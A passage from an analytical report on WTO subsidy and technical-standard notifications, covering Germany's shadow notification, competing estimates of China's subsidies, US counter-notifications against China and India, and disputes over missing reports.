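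Uganda, the clearest case, is one of the least-developed countries, which as a group have submitted only about 40% of their regular goods notifications. Yet Davis and Li report that its notices on standards and food safety grew from fewer than five a year in the 1990s to more than 200 a year since 2010. Each member numbers its notices on technical standards in sequence. Uganda had reached 2,238 by 20 October 2025, according to Plexconcil's *Country-wise Technical Barriers to Trade Notifications* (2025), a list from India's plastics export council. The United States had reached 2,253 by 8 December, according to ÚNMZ's *Nové notifikace* (2025), a weekly list from the Czech standards office.

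However, the African total overstates the work involved. Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda draft many standards together, and each joint draft receives a number from each of them. Freyr Solutions' *WTO Circulates DEAS 1142* (2025) describes a draft East African standard for liquid glass cleaner that had five original numbers and ten more for follow-up notices. If the total counts each number separately, and if all 2,400 African notices were joint notices like these, they would represent about 480 different drafts and 15% of the world's total instead of 46%. The true share must be between these two percentages, since Uganda also notifies drafts alone and the other twelve African members are not part of this group.

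The notices also differ greatly in importance. One from Uganda covers a draft standard for portable poultry waterers, listed in ChemSpain's *Obstaculos Tecnicos al Comercio TBT Marzo 2025* (2025), while US notice number 2,253 covers a proposal to rewrite the national fuel economy standards for cars, yet each counts as one notice. The total of 5,206 notices also can't be converted into a submission rate, because nobody knows how many new rules members should have notified. A government that made no new rules and one that made rules but didn't report them would both have zero notices.

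Even with these corrections, the East African countries send notices more steadily than would be expected if they lacked capacity in general. Their capacity depends on the task. A notice about a draft standard concerns a single document, and the office that wrote it already knows the product, the purpose and the text, whereas a subsidy report needs information from every ministry and province. A country can easily have enough staff to send the notices but too few to compile the report. More than half of Africa's WTO members are not among the 17, so a lack of capacity may still be what stops many of them.

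Notices of new product rules are also more useful to exporters than subsidy reports. Exporters may have to change a label or a product before a rule takes effect, and their governments can still object while it is a draft. Trade bodies such as India's plastics council pass the notices on to the firms concerned. According to the WTO, members discussed 201 concerns in the committee on technical standards and 79 in the committee on food safety in the year to October 2025. A subsidy report usually describes money that the government has already paid, so foreign firms can no longer prevent the payment.

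Notifying a draft standard also carries less stigma than reporting a subsidy. A delegate to the food safety committee told Davis and Li that more notifications are "not a sign of more problems" but of a more open country. Notifying a standard still carries some risk. Lam (2026), in *Backtracking Under Scrutiny*, argues that other members judge a government's motives by the evidence it sends with its notice. Too little evidence makes a rule look protectionist and attracts objections, but extensive documentation can also backfire. Usually, though, the government just has to explain or amend the draft. A subsidy report can help a rival build a case for countervailing duties on the firms the government is trying to support, and those firms gain nothing from the disclosure.

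## Reports compared with outside measurements of subsidies

Officials who fear how rivals will use a subsidy report can also file one that leaves out most of the subsidies. The submission rate does not measure such omissions. Researchers have looked for them by comparing governments' reports with outside lists and estimates of subsidies.

### Germany's report for 2006

In *WTO Subsidy Notifications*, Thöne and Dobroschke (2008) of the University of Cologne compared Germany's official subsidy notification for 2006 with their own count. The government had reported 11 programmes worth €1.25 billion. They found 180 programmes worth €10.8 billion that they believed it should have reported. IISD's Global Subsidies Initiative commissioned this shadow notification to test the reporting template that Steenblik and Simón had proposed.

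They picked Germany because it publishes a great deal about its subsidies at home but had one of the poorest notification records among large, rich economies. The federal government had issued a subsidy report every two years for four decades, and the budgets of the sixteen states list their programmes in detail. Because they chose a country where they expected a large gap, the result does not show how large the gap is for the average member.

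Each programme had to pass four tests to get on the list. First, the researchers excluded subsidies for services, which the SCM Agreement does not cover, and for farming, which members customarily report only under the separate agriculture agreement, but kept those for forestry and fishing. The other three tests came from the SCM Agreement: a financial contribution or price support, a benefit, and specificity.

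When in doubt, they included the programme, and two of these choices are debatable. They counted reduced sales taxes on particular goods as a benefit to producers, because sellers usually keep part of a tax cut meant for consumers. They also counted all aid to particular regions, although Article 2.2 refers to subsidies limited to "certain enterprises" within a region. They admitted that their reading did not fully match that wording.

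In other respects their list is too short. They relied on the federal subsidy report and the state budgets, so they missed subsidies from local governments, one-off state grants and programmes run through specialised state banks. They also left out the above-market prices that electricity suppliers had to pay by law for renewable power, which cost €3.3 billion in 2006. They think the WTO definition covers such payments even though the government never handles the money.

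Germany's report covered 11 of the 180 programmes in the shadow notification (6%) and €1.25 billion of the €10.8 billion in subsidies (12%). Adding the renewable power law to the total would lower the share by value to 9%. The federal amounts are for 2006 while most of the state amounts are budget plans for 2007, but this makes little difference because the states paid only 15% of the total.

The figure by number depends heavily on very small programmes, as the sizes of the 180 show.

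| Amount per programme per year | Programmes | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|
| Over €10 million | 41 | 98% |
| €100,000 to €10 million | 115 | 2% |
| Under €100,000 | 24 | 0.007% |

Germany could have covered almost all the subsidy money by reporting 41 programmes. The Agreement sets no minimum size, so the duty covers even two fishing programmes of €2,000 each. Thöne and Dobroschke consider the lack of a minimum one of the main reasons for poor reporting, since even a willing government must gather details of subsidies that no rival would challenge.

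But Germany left out large programmes, so small size cannot explain its omissions. Five programmes on the list cost more than €1 billion each, and the official total of €1.25 billion could include at most one of them. The largest, a tax exemption for biofuels, cost €2.1 billion, more than the official total.

The entries Germany did send were also uninformative. One regional development scheme accounted for more than 81% of the reported money, or about €1 billion. Governments that report a regional scheme do not have to list the industries that benefit, so a foreign competitor could not tell from the entry who had received the money. The other ten programmes came to about €240 million, or 2% of the shadow total.

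Germany also repeatedly reported that regional scheme as €1 million when it was more than €1 billion. Yet it listed a discount on land-use charges in Berlin as €39,785.27. Its only entry for the state of Brandenburg was a grant to a paper mill. The latest information in that entry was an approval from 2002, although the mill had been running since 2004. The researchers thought some entries looked "compiled with the clear expectation that nobody will ever read them".

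### The German government's reply

A parliamentary committee questioned the German government about the findings. According to IISD's *German government reacts to criticism over WTO subsidy notifications*, the government called the shadow notification "altogether too extensive" and argued that it should not have to report subsidies when there was some doubt that they distorted trade.

This is hard to reconcile with Article 25.2, which covers every specific subsidy whether or not it distorts trade. If each government could leave out the subsidies it thought harmless, other members could not judge for themselves whether those subsidies were harmless.

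The reply is more convincing for the doubtful cases, such as regional aid open to every firm in an area. But even without any regional aid, the list would still total about €8.5 billion.

The German government also denied having one of the poorest records among rich countries and pointed out that the United States had reported only up to 2004. IISD replied that the latest American report ran to 171 pages and the latest German one to 11. Germany's reporting was more up to date but much shorter, so a comparison based only on submission rates would favour Germany.

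### Fishing subsidies in the German list

The shadow notification also gives some idea of how well Germany reported fishing subsidies before the Fisheries Agreement existed. It lists 23 programmes for fishing and fish processing. At most eight of the 11 programmes in the official report could have concerned fishing, since the other three were the regional scheme, the Berlin land discount and the paper mill. Unless one entry covered several programmes, Germany left out at least 15 of the 23.

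Fishing and forestry together made up 72 of the 180 programmes (40%) but no more than €100 million, less than 1% of the value. Germany's fishing reports could therefore be almost empty without noticeably lowering the share of subsidies, by value, that it reported. Germany also has a small fishing industry, so its record is weak evidence about the countries with the largest fleets.

### Unanswered questions in the 2021 reports

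A programme that appears in a report may still lack the details that would make the entry useful. The Secretariat's spreadsheet of the 2021 reports can be used to look for such gaps, but they are hard to count. Mong and Xiang entered "no response" where a government had printed a question and left the answer blank, added nothing where it had dropped the question, and copied "nil" or "n/a" where it had written that.

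Counting the "no response" entries would therefore miss every skipped question and include many harmless blanks, particularly under item 8, the layout rule, which governments very often leave empty.

Mong and Xiang give no total for any of these gaps. The closest thing to a published tally is a remark by Xiang, Yin and Zi (2026), in the appendix to *Two Decades of Chinese Industry Subsidies*, that the United States left the highest percentage of mandatory questions unanswered among the major economies. They give no percentages and are defending China's reports against American criticism, but Xiang helped build the spreadsheet and knows the data well.

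The United States also reported more programmes for 2019–2020 than any other member, according to the same paper. A government can therefore report many programmes without giving enough information about each.

Missing amounts are the most serious gap for a reader who wants to know how much support a rival industry receives. Only about a third of the central government entries in China's reports include an amount. Tax breaks make up about 60% of the central government programmes, and none has an amount. For the other programmes, about four fifths of the yearly entries have one.

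Xiang and colleagues treat this as natural because a tax break has no budget. But a government can estimate the revenue it gives up. Germany does so in its own subsidy report, which is how the shadow notification could value the biofuel exemption at €2.1 billion.

Notifications were also incomplete before the 2021 cycle. Thöne and Dobroschke cite a 2006 WTO report which found that many members gave no amounts or gave them unsystematically. The template Thöne and Dobroschke tested has no space for the trade statistics in item 10 because governments so rarely supplied them.

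The spreadsheet cannot show whether answers have improved since. According to Xiang and colleagues, the Secretariat released it in 2023 and soon dropped the project because some members objected. The WTO's page for the database mentions only the 2021 cycle.

### Inventories that use other definitions

Comparing a government's report with an existing total is faster than making a shadow notification, but it is risky because existing totals can differ widely. For 2004, Germany reported €1.58 billion in subsidies to the WTO. The European Commission put German state aid at €17.2 billion, the national accounts recorded €29.0 billion in subsidies, and the federal government's own subsidy report gave €55.4 billion.

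Germany's report was 9%, 5% or 3% complete, depending on which of three official totals it is compared with. None of these totals follows the WTO definition of a subsidy. Thöne and Dobroschke had to examine programmes one at a time to reach a defensible figure.

Global Trade Alert, a private project that monitors trade policy, has the same difficulty with numbers of subsidies. Its *Subsidies and market access* (2021) is an inventory of subsidies to companies by China, the EU and the United States. VoxEU's *Subsidies and market access*, a summary of the work, explains that the inventory relies almost exclusively on sources other than WTO notifications because of widespread concern about the notifications' accuracy, completeness and timeliness. This makes the inventory a largely independent check on the notifications. Global Trade Alert does not claim to have found every subsidy.

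However, the inventory lists policy changes and individual awards, while a notification lists programmes. Arvenia would report its shipyard grant as one programme, but an inventory of this kind might have six entries for it: the original law, a later extension and separate payments to four shipyards. That difference would not show whether Arvenia had left anything out. In 2021 the inventory held 5,977 policy changes and awards for countries other than China, the EU and the United States, and subtracting the number of notified programmes from that total would not give the number of unreported ones.

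Counts of notified programmes are also hard to compare between countries. Xiang and colleagues found that a country with 10% higher income per head reports about 8% more programmes, and that income accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Richer countries may have more subsidies, report them more fully or divide them into smaller programmes, and the count alone doesn't show which of these explains the difference.

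The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a database that identifies the support individual manufacturing companies receive, as Rubini notes in the volume edited by Baroncini. This is closer to what a competitor wants to know than a notification, which lists programmes and normally does not name recipients. To compare the two, a researcher would have to trace each company's support back to the programme that provided it.

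Rubini adds that inventories not based on government data need to be verified in some way. Firms that know about a foreign subsidy may also keep quiet for fear of retaliation. An outside inventory can therefore have gaps, and even if it matches a government's report, both may still have missed the same subsidies.

### Estimates of China's subsidies

*Foul Play?* (Liu, Langhammer and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief from Germany's Kiel Institute, gives the most quoted figure for China. It puts industrial subsidies at about €221 billion in 2019, or 1.73% of GDP, which is at least three to four times the share in large EU and OECD countries.

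The figure comes from *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy 2022), a study written for the Washington think tank CSIS with US State Department funding. The two publications therefore report the same estimate, and their agreement does not confirm it. DiPippo and colleagues describe the estimate as conservative.

The amounts in China's reports come to about 0.8% of GDP a year, according to Xiang and colleagues, who turned the reports for 2001 to 2022 into a database of 1,256 programmes. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that China reports less than half of its subsidies. DiPippo and colleagues count tax breaks and below-market credit, for which China's reports give no amounts, but leave out farming and infrastructure. Farming alone receives 46.6% of the money in China's reports.

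Xiang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They note that 0.8% is close to the 0.9% that *Red Ink* gives for what they call directly comparable categories. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the 0.8% includes farm subsidies, which *Red Ink* excludes. If farming's share in 2019 was the same as over the whole period, China's other reported subsidies came to only about 0.4% of GDP.

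Their money figures are also inconsistent, so at least one must be wrong. They put the total for farming at about 40 trillion yuan over 22 years, or 1.8 trillion a year, but all the reported amounts for 2019, at 0.8% of GDP, would come to only about 0.8 trillion yuan.

Other estimates for China differ even more. The Wire China reported that Kennedy, who co-wrote *Red Ink*, later changed some of its assumptions and arrived at 4.9% of GDP. A study by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao puts the cost of China's industrial policy at 4.4% of GDP in 2023, including cash subsidies of 2.0% of GDP, according to the Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *China's Self-Sabotaging Industrial Policy and Lessons for America*. ITIF (2025) quotes a much lower figure from the Kiel Institute that covers only direct subsidies to 5,260 listed companies. These came to €35.3 billion in 2022, or about 0.2% of GDP.

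The next table divides the 0.8% in China's reports by each of these.

| Estimate | What it covers | Share of GDP | China's reported amounts as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel, listed companies | Direct subsidies to 5,260 firms, 2022 | about 0.2% | about 400% |
| *Red Ink*, also used by Kiel | Industrial support including tax breaks and cheap credit, 2019 | 1.73% | 46% |
| Garcia-Macia and colleagues, cash only | Cash subsidies, 2023 | 2.0% | 40% |
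| Garcia-Macia and colleagues, total | Also tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land | 4.4% | 18% |
| Kennedy's revision | As *Red Ink*, with other assumptions | 4.9% | 16% |

Every row uses the same reports from China, so the percentages range from 16% to 400% only because the researchers chose to measure different things. None of the percentages measures completeness in the WTO's sense.

China may be under-reporting its subsidies, since some of the below-market credit in the larger estimates probably goes to particular firms and belongs in its reports. But an estimate for the whole economy does not identify the loans, so another government could not use it to ask about a particular missing programme.

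### Matching China's reports with individual subsidies

Xiang and colleagues also checked China's reports against individual subsidies, which avoids the problem with totals. They collected 3,559 mentions of Chinese subsidies from American countervailing duty cases, in which US officials investigate whether particular imports are subsidized. After removing vague descriptions, they found that about 80% of the subsidies appeared in China's reports. They believe nobody had examined this systematically before.

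The 80% figure is not comparable with Germany's 6%. China reports very broad programmes, each of which may contain many separate policies. Those of the central government have an average budget of 12.6 billion yuan a year. A grant in an American case counts as a match if it fits under one of these programmes, whether or not China included the amount. By the same method, Germany's single regional scheme might have matched many separate grants. The American cases also cover only Chinese exports to the United States that American producers complained about.

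Export credits were the most common subsidies without a match, followed by grants for firms listing on a stock exchange and exemptions from stamp duty. Xiang and colleagues suggest that such measures arguably need not be reported because they are not specific. That is doubtful for export credits, since the Agreement treats any subsidy that depends on exporting as specific. Some export credits may still fall outside the duty to notify because the borrower pays a market rate.

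A smaller test used Chinese tax law. A legal database contained 12 new tax preferences from 2021 that clearly had to be reported, and China had reported all 12. It had left out one borderline case, an exemption for certain goods that universities, research institutes and libraries import. Twelve measures from one year are a small sample, and tax preferences are easier to find than most subsidies because the government publishes them as formal rules.

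The researchers also looked up the original documents behind China's entries and confirmed at least 70% of them, which accounted for 99% of the reported money. This is good evidence that China did not invent or misdescribe programmes, but the check covered only what China reported, so it could not detect anything China left out.

The omission of China's provincial and city programmes, a large one, came to light in another way. China listed only central government programmes until its report for 2015, when it added the local ones after the EU asked for them. The number of programmes it listed as in force rose from 109 in 2014 to 446 in 2022, mostly because of this change. As in Germany, lower levels of government accounted for most of the programmes but little of the money. The average local programme in China's reports has a budget of 245 million yuan, about a fiftieth of the central average.

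American reports have had less scrutiny of this kind. Xiang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Navarra that found substantial under-reporting by the United States, but they advise caution because the paper's data measure subsidies differently from WTO notifications. The same caution applies to most estimates for China.

### Shadow notifications by outside groups

Thöne and Dobroschke suggested that independent groups could write shadow notifications as a check on governments. The Global Subsidies Initiative planned to have researchers in two or three more countries fill in the same template, and then to encourage others to do the same.

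To make such reports easier to use, the two researchers designed a code for each subsidy. It contains the country and level of government, a serial number, a version number, the year of the first report, and the letter N for a notified subsidy or NN for one the government has not notified. Serial numbers from 90001 up are reserved for unreported subsidies. If outsiders discovered in 2025 that Arvenia had not reported its shipyard grant, the code might be XA-00-00-90001-1-2025-NN, where 00-00 shows that the national government pays the grant.

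The Secretariat would assign the NN codes provisionally, creating a public list of unreported subsidies that members could consult in each cycle instead of searching for the gaps again. But to assign a code, the Secretariat would have to rule that a member had failed to report a subsidy, which it has no authority to do.

Fossil fuels would be a practical subject for outside groups because the International Energy Agency already estimates subsidies for coal, oil, gas and electricity, and the German shadow notification includes aid to hard coal. A group would still have to break the estimates down by programme and test each programme for specificity. Selling petrol cheaply to everyone may cost a government a great deal without being a specific subsidy, whereas a grant to three coal mines is clearly specific.

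Outside groups can prepare shadow notifications only where governments publish detailed budgets. Thöne and Dobroschke say this is feasible where budgets are fairly transparent. Shadow notifications would therefore expose the most gaps in countries with transparent budgets, while a government that publishes little could file a worse report that looks better. Any ranking of members by the gaps that outsiders find would partly reflect how much budget detail each one publishes.

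### Evidence of intent

A gap between a report and an outside list shows that something is missing, but the cause could be concealment, a narrow reading of the rules or neglect. Germany had already described the missing federal programmes in a subsidy report it published in German, so they were not secret. The confusion of a million with a billion and the outdated entry for the paper mill also look more like neglect. After the criticism, however, the government defended its narrow selection to parliament, so it could no longer blame the omissions on an oversight.

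The kinds of subsidy a government leaves out of its reports are better evidence of its reasons than the amount it leaves out. A government trying to avoid disputes would omit the subsidies rivals were most likely to challenge and report the harmless ones. Germany omitted multi-billion-euro energy subsidies, but also dozens of small forestry programmes that no rival would bother to challenge, which suggests that officials made little effort to find programmes of any kind.

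Xiang and colleagues looked for such a pattern in China by checking whether the subsidies missing from its reports were concentrated in industries that were large, were research-intensive or had many state-owned firms. They found no sign of it, but their estimates are imprecise, so they could have missed a moderate pattern. They also compared industries rather than types of subsidy, and export credit, the type most often missing, is among the most exposed to legal challenge.

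They also argue that China would gain little by hiding programmes, because American investigators need to know what each firm received and find this in company accounts and government gazettes, not in broad notifications. This is a reasonable point about countervailing duties, but it also means that a complete list of programmes does not prove openness, since a government can report every programme under headings too broad to be of much use to its rivals.

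A government's response after someone points out a gap is more informative. China added local programmes to its notifications at the EU's request, which shows that its officials could collect the information when asked. It does not show whether they had withheld it before or had never tried to gather it.

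## Questions, counter-notifications and disputes over missing reports

When a subsidy report is missing or lacks detail, other members can ask about it in writing, submit their own list of the missing subsidies or start a formal dispute. They ask questions routinely but seldom submit lists. Their disputes are usually about the subsidy itself, with the missing report as an additional complaint.

### American questions to China in 2009

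In October 2009 the United States sent China fifteen items about its subsidies. They appear in the WTO's *Transitional Review Mechanism* (2009), named after a special review of compliance that China's terms of entry provided for. Since joining the WTO in December 2001, China had submitted one subsidy report, in 2006, which included no programmes from provinces or cities. The United States asked what China had done in the past year to collect the missing information, and when it would report subsidies from every level of government.

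American officials had asked China about a notification before. By their account, China replied only that it was still working on one and gave no date. At the 2008 review, Chinese officials also said that they were devoting more resources to reviewing local programmes. Both answers come from American summaries, which may leave out part of China's case.

Some questions were much more specific, because the Americans had read the textile plans of individual cities and provinces. A plan from the city of Wuxi set aside over 411 million yuan for one company's "high-grade apparel for foreign trade". Hunan province promised "subsidies and rewards" for exports of ramie, a plant fibre. The United States asked whether firms had to export to get the money, a requirement that would make the subsidies illegal under the SCM Agreement.

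The WTO circulated the American questions to all members in 2009, so other members could read about the Wuxi and Hunan plans. China first reported local programmes in July 2016, six years and nine months later. The *Subsidies Enforcement Annual Report to the Congress* (2025), by the Office of the United States Trade Representative and the U.S. Department of Commerce, calls that report a very small sample of the local programmes and says that China had already ended most of those it listed.

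Answers can come much faster when one ministry has the information. On 22 November 2024, Türkiye sent the United States questions about new American rules on countervailing duties, which the Commerce Department had written itself. The United States answered three weeks later, on 13 December.

### Who asks and who answers

The WTO agenda for the October 2024 special meeting lists 26 initial sets of questions about members' reports. Australia sent 13 of them, the United Kingdom nine, the United States two, and Japan and Canada one each.

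Members had replied to 18 of the 26 sets of questions by the date of the agenda. Brazil, Norway, Russia, Nepal, Eswatini and Vanuatu had not replied, while Türkiye and the United States had answered the United Kingdom but not Australia. China had answered all four members that questioned it. It had also answered follow-up questions from the United Kingdom, but not yet those from the United States. These figures are not a general response rate, because some questions may have been recent and the agenda leaves out reports whose review had ended.

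The European Union received one question, from Australia, and replied to it. The agenda lists questions and replies but not their contents. At both regular meetings in 2024, China complained that parts of two American laws, one of them on chip subsidies, were discriminatory and broke WTO rules. The United States replied that the aid complied with the rules and that the measures were public.

The WTO numbers the questions and replies about each member's subsidies in a single sequence, so a member's highest number on the October 2024 agenda is a rough measure of how much scrutiny it has received since it joined.

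| Member | Highest document number, October 2024 |
|---|---|
| China | 134 |
| United States | 94 |
| European Union | 93 |
| Japan | 87 |
| Canada | 80 |
| South Korea | 71 |
| Australia | 69 |
| Brazil | 59 |
| Türkiye | 50 |
| Malaysia | 33 |
| Norway | 31 |
| Russia | 21 |
| Mauritius | 11 |
| Kenya | 2 |
| Nepal, Eswatini, Vanuatu | 1 each |

Nepal, Eswatini, Vanuatu and Kenya had each just received their first set of questions. Kenya received its questions after submitting one document in place of sixteen separate reports.

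A member that has never reported does not appear on this agenda, because the special meetings review submitted reports. Other members may still ask about its subsidies, but only if they already know or suspect something. A government can therefore largely avoid questions by not reporting. The Committee reviewed reports from 45 members in 2024. According to USTR and the Commerce Department, numerous others, many of them poorer countries, have never submitted one. Most of the detail in the record of questions concerns about a dozen economies, and there is almost nothing on the members that report least.

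### China's reports since 2006

China has received the most questions and has the best-documented reporting history. The table follows the American account, which is hostile to China but gives dates that anyone can check against the WTO's archive.

| Submitted | Years covered | Levels of government |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2001–2004 | Central only |
| Late 2011 | 2005–2008 | Central only |
| October 2015 | 2009–2014 | Central only |
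| July 2016 | 2001–2014 | Local only, a limited range |
| 2018 | 2015–2016 | Central and local in one document for the first time |
| July 2019 | 2017–2018 | Both, with at least two programmes from every province |
| July 2023 | Not given | Both |

The American account leaves out China's report for the 2021 cycle, which is in the Secretariat's spreadsheet. Xiang and colleagues attribute the addition of local programmes, probably in the July 2016 report, to a request from the EU. The United States had been asking for these programmes to be included since at least 2009, so the EU's request alone is unlikely to explain the addition.

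China's reports have become much more punctual. Its subsidies for 2005 were almost six years old when China reported them, and some of the local subsidies in the 2016 report dated from 2001. The 2018 report was still more than a year late, and China submitted it the day before other members reviewed its trade policy. But the reports of July 2019 and July 2023 came at most a month after their 30 June deadlines.

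USTR and the Commerce Department now complain mainly about what China's reports contain. They say that China lists many insignificant programmes, and some that it need not report, while leaving out important ones for steel, aluminium, semiconductors and fishing. They call the 2019 report, with about 500 programmes, "a minor step forward", and say the 2023 report contained over 150, mostly social welfare programmes or others that China did not have to report. Xiang and colleagues' count of 446 for 2022 is much higher, presumably because they divided the entries differently. The drop from 500 to 150 is therefore weak evidence that China reported less.

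The United States has also tried to get documents through China's "enquiry point". When China joined the WTO, it agreed to supply trade measures on request through this channel. In 2020 American officials asked for measures on semiconductors and fishing, and they say China refused without a valid reason.

### The American lists of October 2011

On 6 October 2011 the United States submitted counter-notifications on China and India. USTR's *United States Details China and India Subsidy Programs in Submission to WTO* (2011) put the number of unreported programmes at nearly 200 for China and 50 for India, and quoted Trade Representative Ron Kirk calling the situation "simply intolerable".

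The WTO's *Request from the United States to China* (2011) lists 198 entries, so the announced figure is right if each entry is a programme. But many are other things, such as a city's circular, a national law or a five-year plan. The United States itself said that nine of them only set a framework or made sense together with other measures. One decision by the city of Wenzhou, number 147 of 2006, appears twice under slightly different translations.

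The largest group has 92 entries and covers awards for "famous brands" that sold well abroad. According to the United States, 83 local measures on the list grew out of that one central government initiative. Counting the 92 entries as a single programme and leaving out the nine framework entries would reduce the total from 198 to 98. But each city that paid its own awards arguably ran its own programme, so neither total is clearly wrong.

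According to the United States, China had already ended, or agreed to end, the measures in 103 of the 198 entries on the list, mostly after the United States and other members brought disputes about them. China still had to report these measures for the years they were in force. Such late reports would help other members check China's past conduct, but not identify the subsidies their exporters faced by the time the reports arrived.

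The WTO's *Request from the United States to India* (2011) lists the announced 50 measures, 27 central and 23 state. India had submitted no subsidy notifications between 2001 and its recent reports for 2003–2009, which covered only three export programmes. The list contains some duplication, since seven of the state entries come from Jharkhand's 2001 industrial policy and one of them appears to cover the other six.

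Neither list includes amounts. The entries give the titles, dates and numbers of official documents, sometimes with a web address. They can show that a government left something out, but a competitor would not learn from them how much support a rival firm received.

American officials already had most of this information from countervailing duty investigations, earlier WTO disputes and, for China, an inquiry into green technology that began in 2010. They left out other Chinese programmes because they benefited particular companies that had supplied confidential data. Few governments investigate foreign subsidies on this scale, which is one reason counter-notifications are rare. Relying on these investigations also skews the lists towards industries that compete with American producers.

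### What China and India did next

China submitted its second report before the end of 2011, within three months of the American counter-notification. The counter-notification may have hastened the report but cannot have been the only cause, since a report covering four years takes time to prepare and China had been saying since at least 2008 that it was working on one. The new report contained no local programmes, although more than 100 of those in the counter-notification were local.

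The United States therefore continued to file counter-notifications. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2016) describes a third one on China, submitted in 2015 and covering what China calls strategic and emerging industries. At that point, China had still not reported hundreds of the subsidies listed in the earlier ones. The United States also formally asked China that year to disclose all its support for fishing. In 2016 it submitted a fourth counter-notification, on fishing subsidies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2017).

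When China did report local programmes in July 2016, many were ones that the United States had first raised in disputes and that China had ended because they were prohibited. China seems to have been readier to report subsidies that other members already knew about and could no longer challenge.

India's response is known from a press report, republished by the Indian trade institute IIFT, that quotes unnamed officials. They defended two textile schemes on the American list, the Technology Upgradation Fund Scheme and the Technology Mission on Cotton, saying both were open to firms selling in India as well as to exporters. They added that India had withdrawn a third scheme on the list, the Duty Entitlement Passbook, in October 2011.

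This is a defence against the charge that the schemes were illegal export subsidies. It does not explain why India had not reported them, because a subsidy limited to textile firms is specific whether or not those firms export. Withdrawing a scheme also does not remove the duty to report it for earlier years.

The same press report says that the United States had asked India to withdraw the two textile schemes. In October 2011 the United States had asked India only to report them. Officials elsewhere who saw this had reason to expect that disclosing a subsidy would lead to demands to end it.

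### The proposal for reply deadlines

Article 25.9 sets no deadline for answers. USTR and the Commerce Department say that many questions remain unanswered, while others get a reply only after many years or only orally. On 21 October 2011, two weeks after the counter-notifications, the United States proposed that the Committee set deadlines for written answers. Under the proposal, unanswered questions would stay on the agenda of the Committee's twice-yearly meetings until the member replied.

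China, Russia, India, South Africa and Brazil objected that strict deadlines would be too burdensome. The United States then weakened the proposal step by step:

| Version | Time for a first answer | Time for follow-up questions | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 days | 30 days | Members would only try to meet the deadlines |
| October 2020 | 60 days | 30 days | Allowance for the time needed to consult provinces |
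| April 2024 | 90 days | 60 days | Longer deadlines |

By October 2023 only China, India and Russia still objected, but their objections blocked the proposal because the Committee decides by consensus. In early 2025 the United States was still promoting the 2024 version. The WTO summary of the October 2026 meeting does not mention the proposal, but it is not a complete record of the discussion.

The 2024 version would probably have little effect. A government that missed the 90-day deadline would face no penalty beyond having the question placed on the next agenda. It could also meet the deadline with an uninformative answer, such as saying that it was still working on its report. But the WTO would have a record of how long each member took to reply, which would make it easier to tell slow governments from those that never answer.

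### A ruling on India's sugar subsidies

In December 2021, a WTO panel ruling on Australia's complaint about Indian support for sugar found that India had violated Articles 25.1 and 25.2 by failing to report subsidies. Third World Network reports that India had not notified the SCM Committee of export subsidies under four schemes, which covered production, buffer stocks, marketing and transport, and duty-free imports. The panel also found that India had breached the separate reporting duty in the agriculture agreement.

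India lost most of the case, but the panel rejected an Australian claim that India should have reported buffer stocks of sugar in the 1990s, according to InDaily Queensland's *How sweet it is* (2021).

The ruling has had little legal force. India announced an appeal, which the Philippine newspaper Malaya said would go "into a legal void" because the WTO's Appellate Body did not have enough judges to hear it. India could therefore leave the findings unresolved, including those on its missing reports.

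Reporting was also a secondary issue in the case. In *Australia's Integrated Executive Summary* (2021), Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, presents the failure to notify as one part of a wider challenge to the subsidies themselves. The United States likewise combined its claims when it challenged Chinese support for car and car-parts exporters. In its Federal Register notice (2012), it first alleges prohibited export subsidies and then adds that China appeared to have failed its transparency obligations. American officials had asked about "export bases" for cars three years earlier, in their questions of October 2009.

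### Whether reporting a subsidy invites a challenge

Governments have some reason to fear that others will use their reports against them. USTR and the Commerce Department write that notifications play "an important role" in US monitoring and enforcement, and IISD describes them as a potentially significant factor in legal disputes. Neither statement includes an example of a government losing a case because of something it had reported.

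China submitted its first report in April 2006. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2007) describes extensive American efforts after that to address prohibited Chinese subsidies, and in 2007 the United States and Mexico opened disputes about Chinese tax breaks. However, the American list of October 2011 includes those tax breaks among the measures missing from China's report, then its only one. If the list is correct, the Americans must have found them elsewhere.

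In most documented instances, investigators discover subsidies through countervailing duty cases and disputes, and their government then complains that the other side never reported them. Other members challenged India's sugar schemes and China's famous-brand awards even though neither had been reported. These cases cannot settle whether hiding a subsidy works, because a successfully hidden subsidy would not appear in any dispute.

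### Why a complaint about a missing report is hard to bring alone

A complaint about non-reporting needs much of the same evidence as a complaint about the subsidy itself. To win a ruling that Arvenia should have reported its shipyard grant, a rival must prove that the grant exists, is a subsidy and is specific. If the rival can also prove that the grant depends on exports, it can have the subsidy declared illegal. If the grant does not depend on exports, the rival must also prove harm to its own industry, but it could then demand that Arvenia withdraw the grant or remove the harm. A ruling on the missing report alone would only get the rival a description of a programme it already knew about.

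Bown and Hillman (2019), in *WTO'ing a Resolution to the China Subsidy Problem*, point out that the Agreement has no penalty for late or missing reports and that WTO remedies apply only to the future. A government that hides a subsidy for ten years and then loses a case owes nothing for those ten years. Bown and Hillman call the notification system "voluntary", which is legally wrong but close to how it works in practice.

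They also report that many potential challengers of Chinese subsidies fear retaliation outside the WTO. A government might accept that risk to protect a large industry, but it is unlikely to do so just to obtain a report. A government that brought such a case would also invite complaints about its own reports, and according to the South Centre no member fully meets its notification duties.

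## Why reports are missing, and proposals to penalise non-reporting

Other members rarely act on a missing report, so each government largely decides for itself whether to send one. Officials and scholars disagree about why so many send nothing, and the remedy depends on the reason. In *Reform of WTO Working Practices*, Wolfe suggests penalties if governments are acting in bad faith, technical assistance if they lack capacity, and a review of the requirements if these are outdated or too complex.

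### Fear of self-incrimination

The 1961 GATT panel blamed fear of exposure for some of the missing reports. It thought this fear was mistaken and said that a report might "dispel undue suspicions". Luca Rubini, in the volume edited by Baroncini, thinks this fear is still the biggest obstacle to transparency. He suspects that the WTO's binding dispute system increased the fear after 1995.

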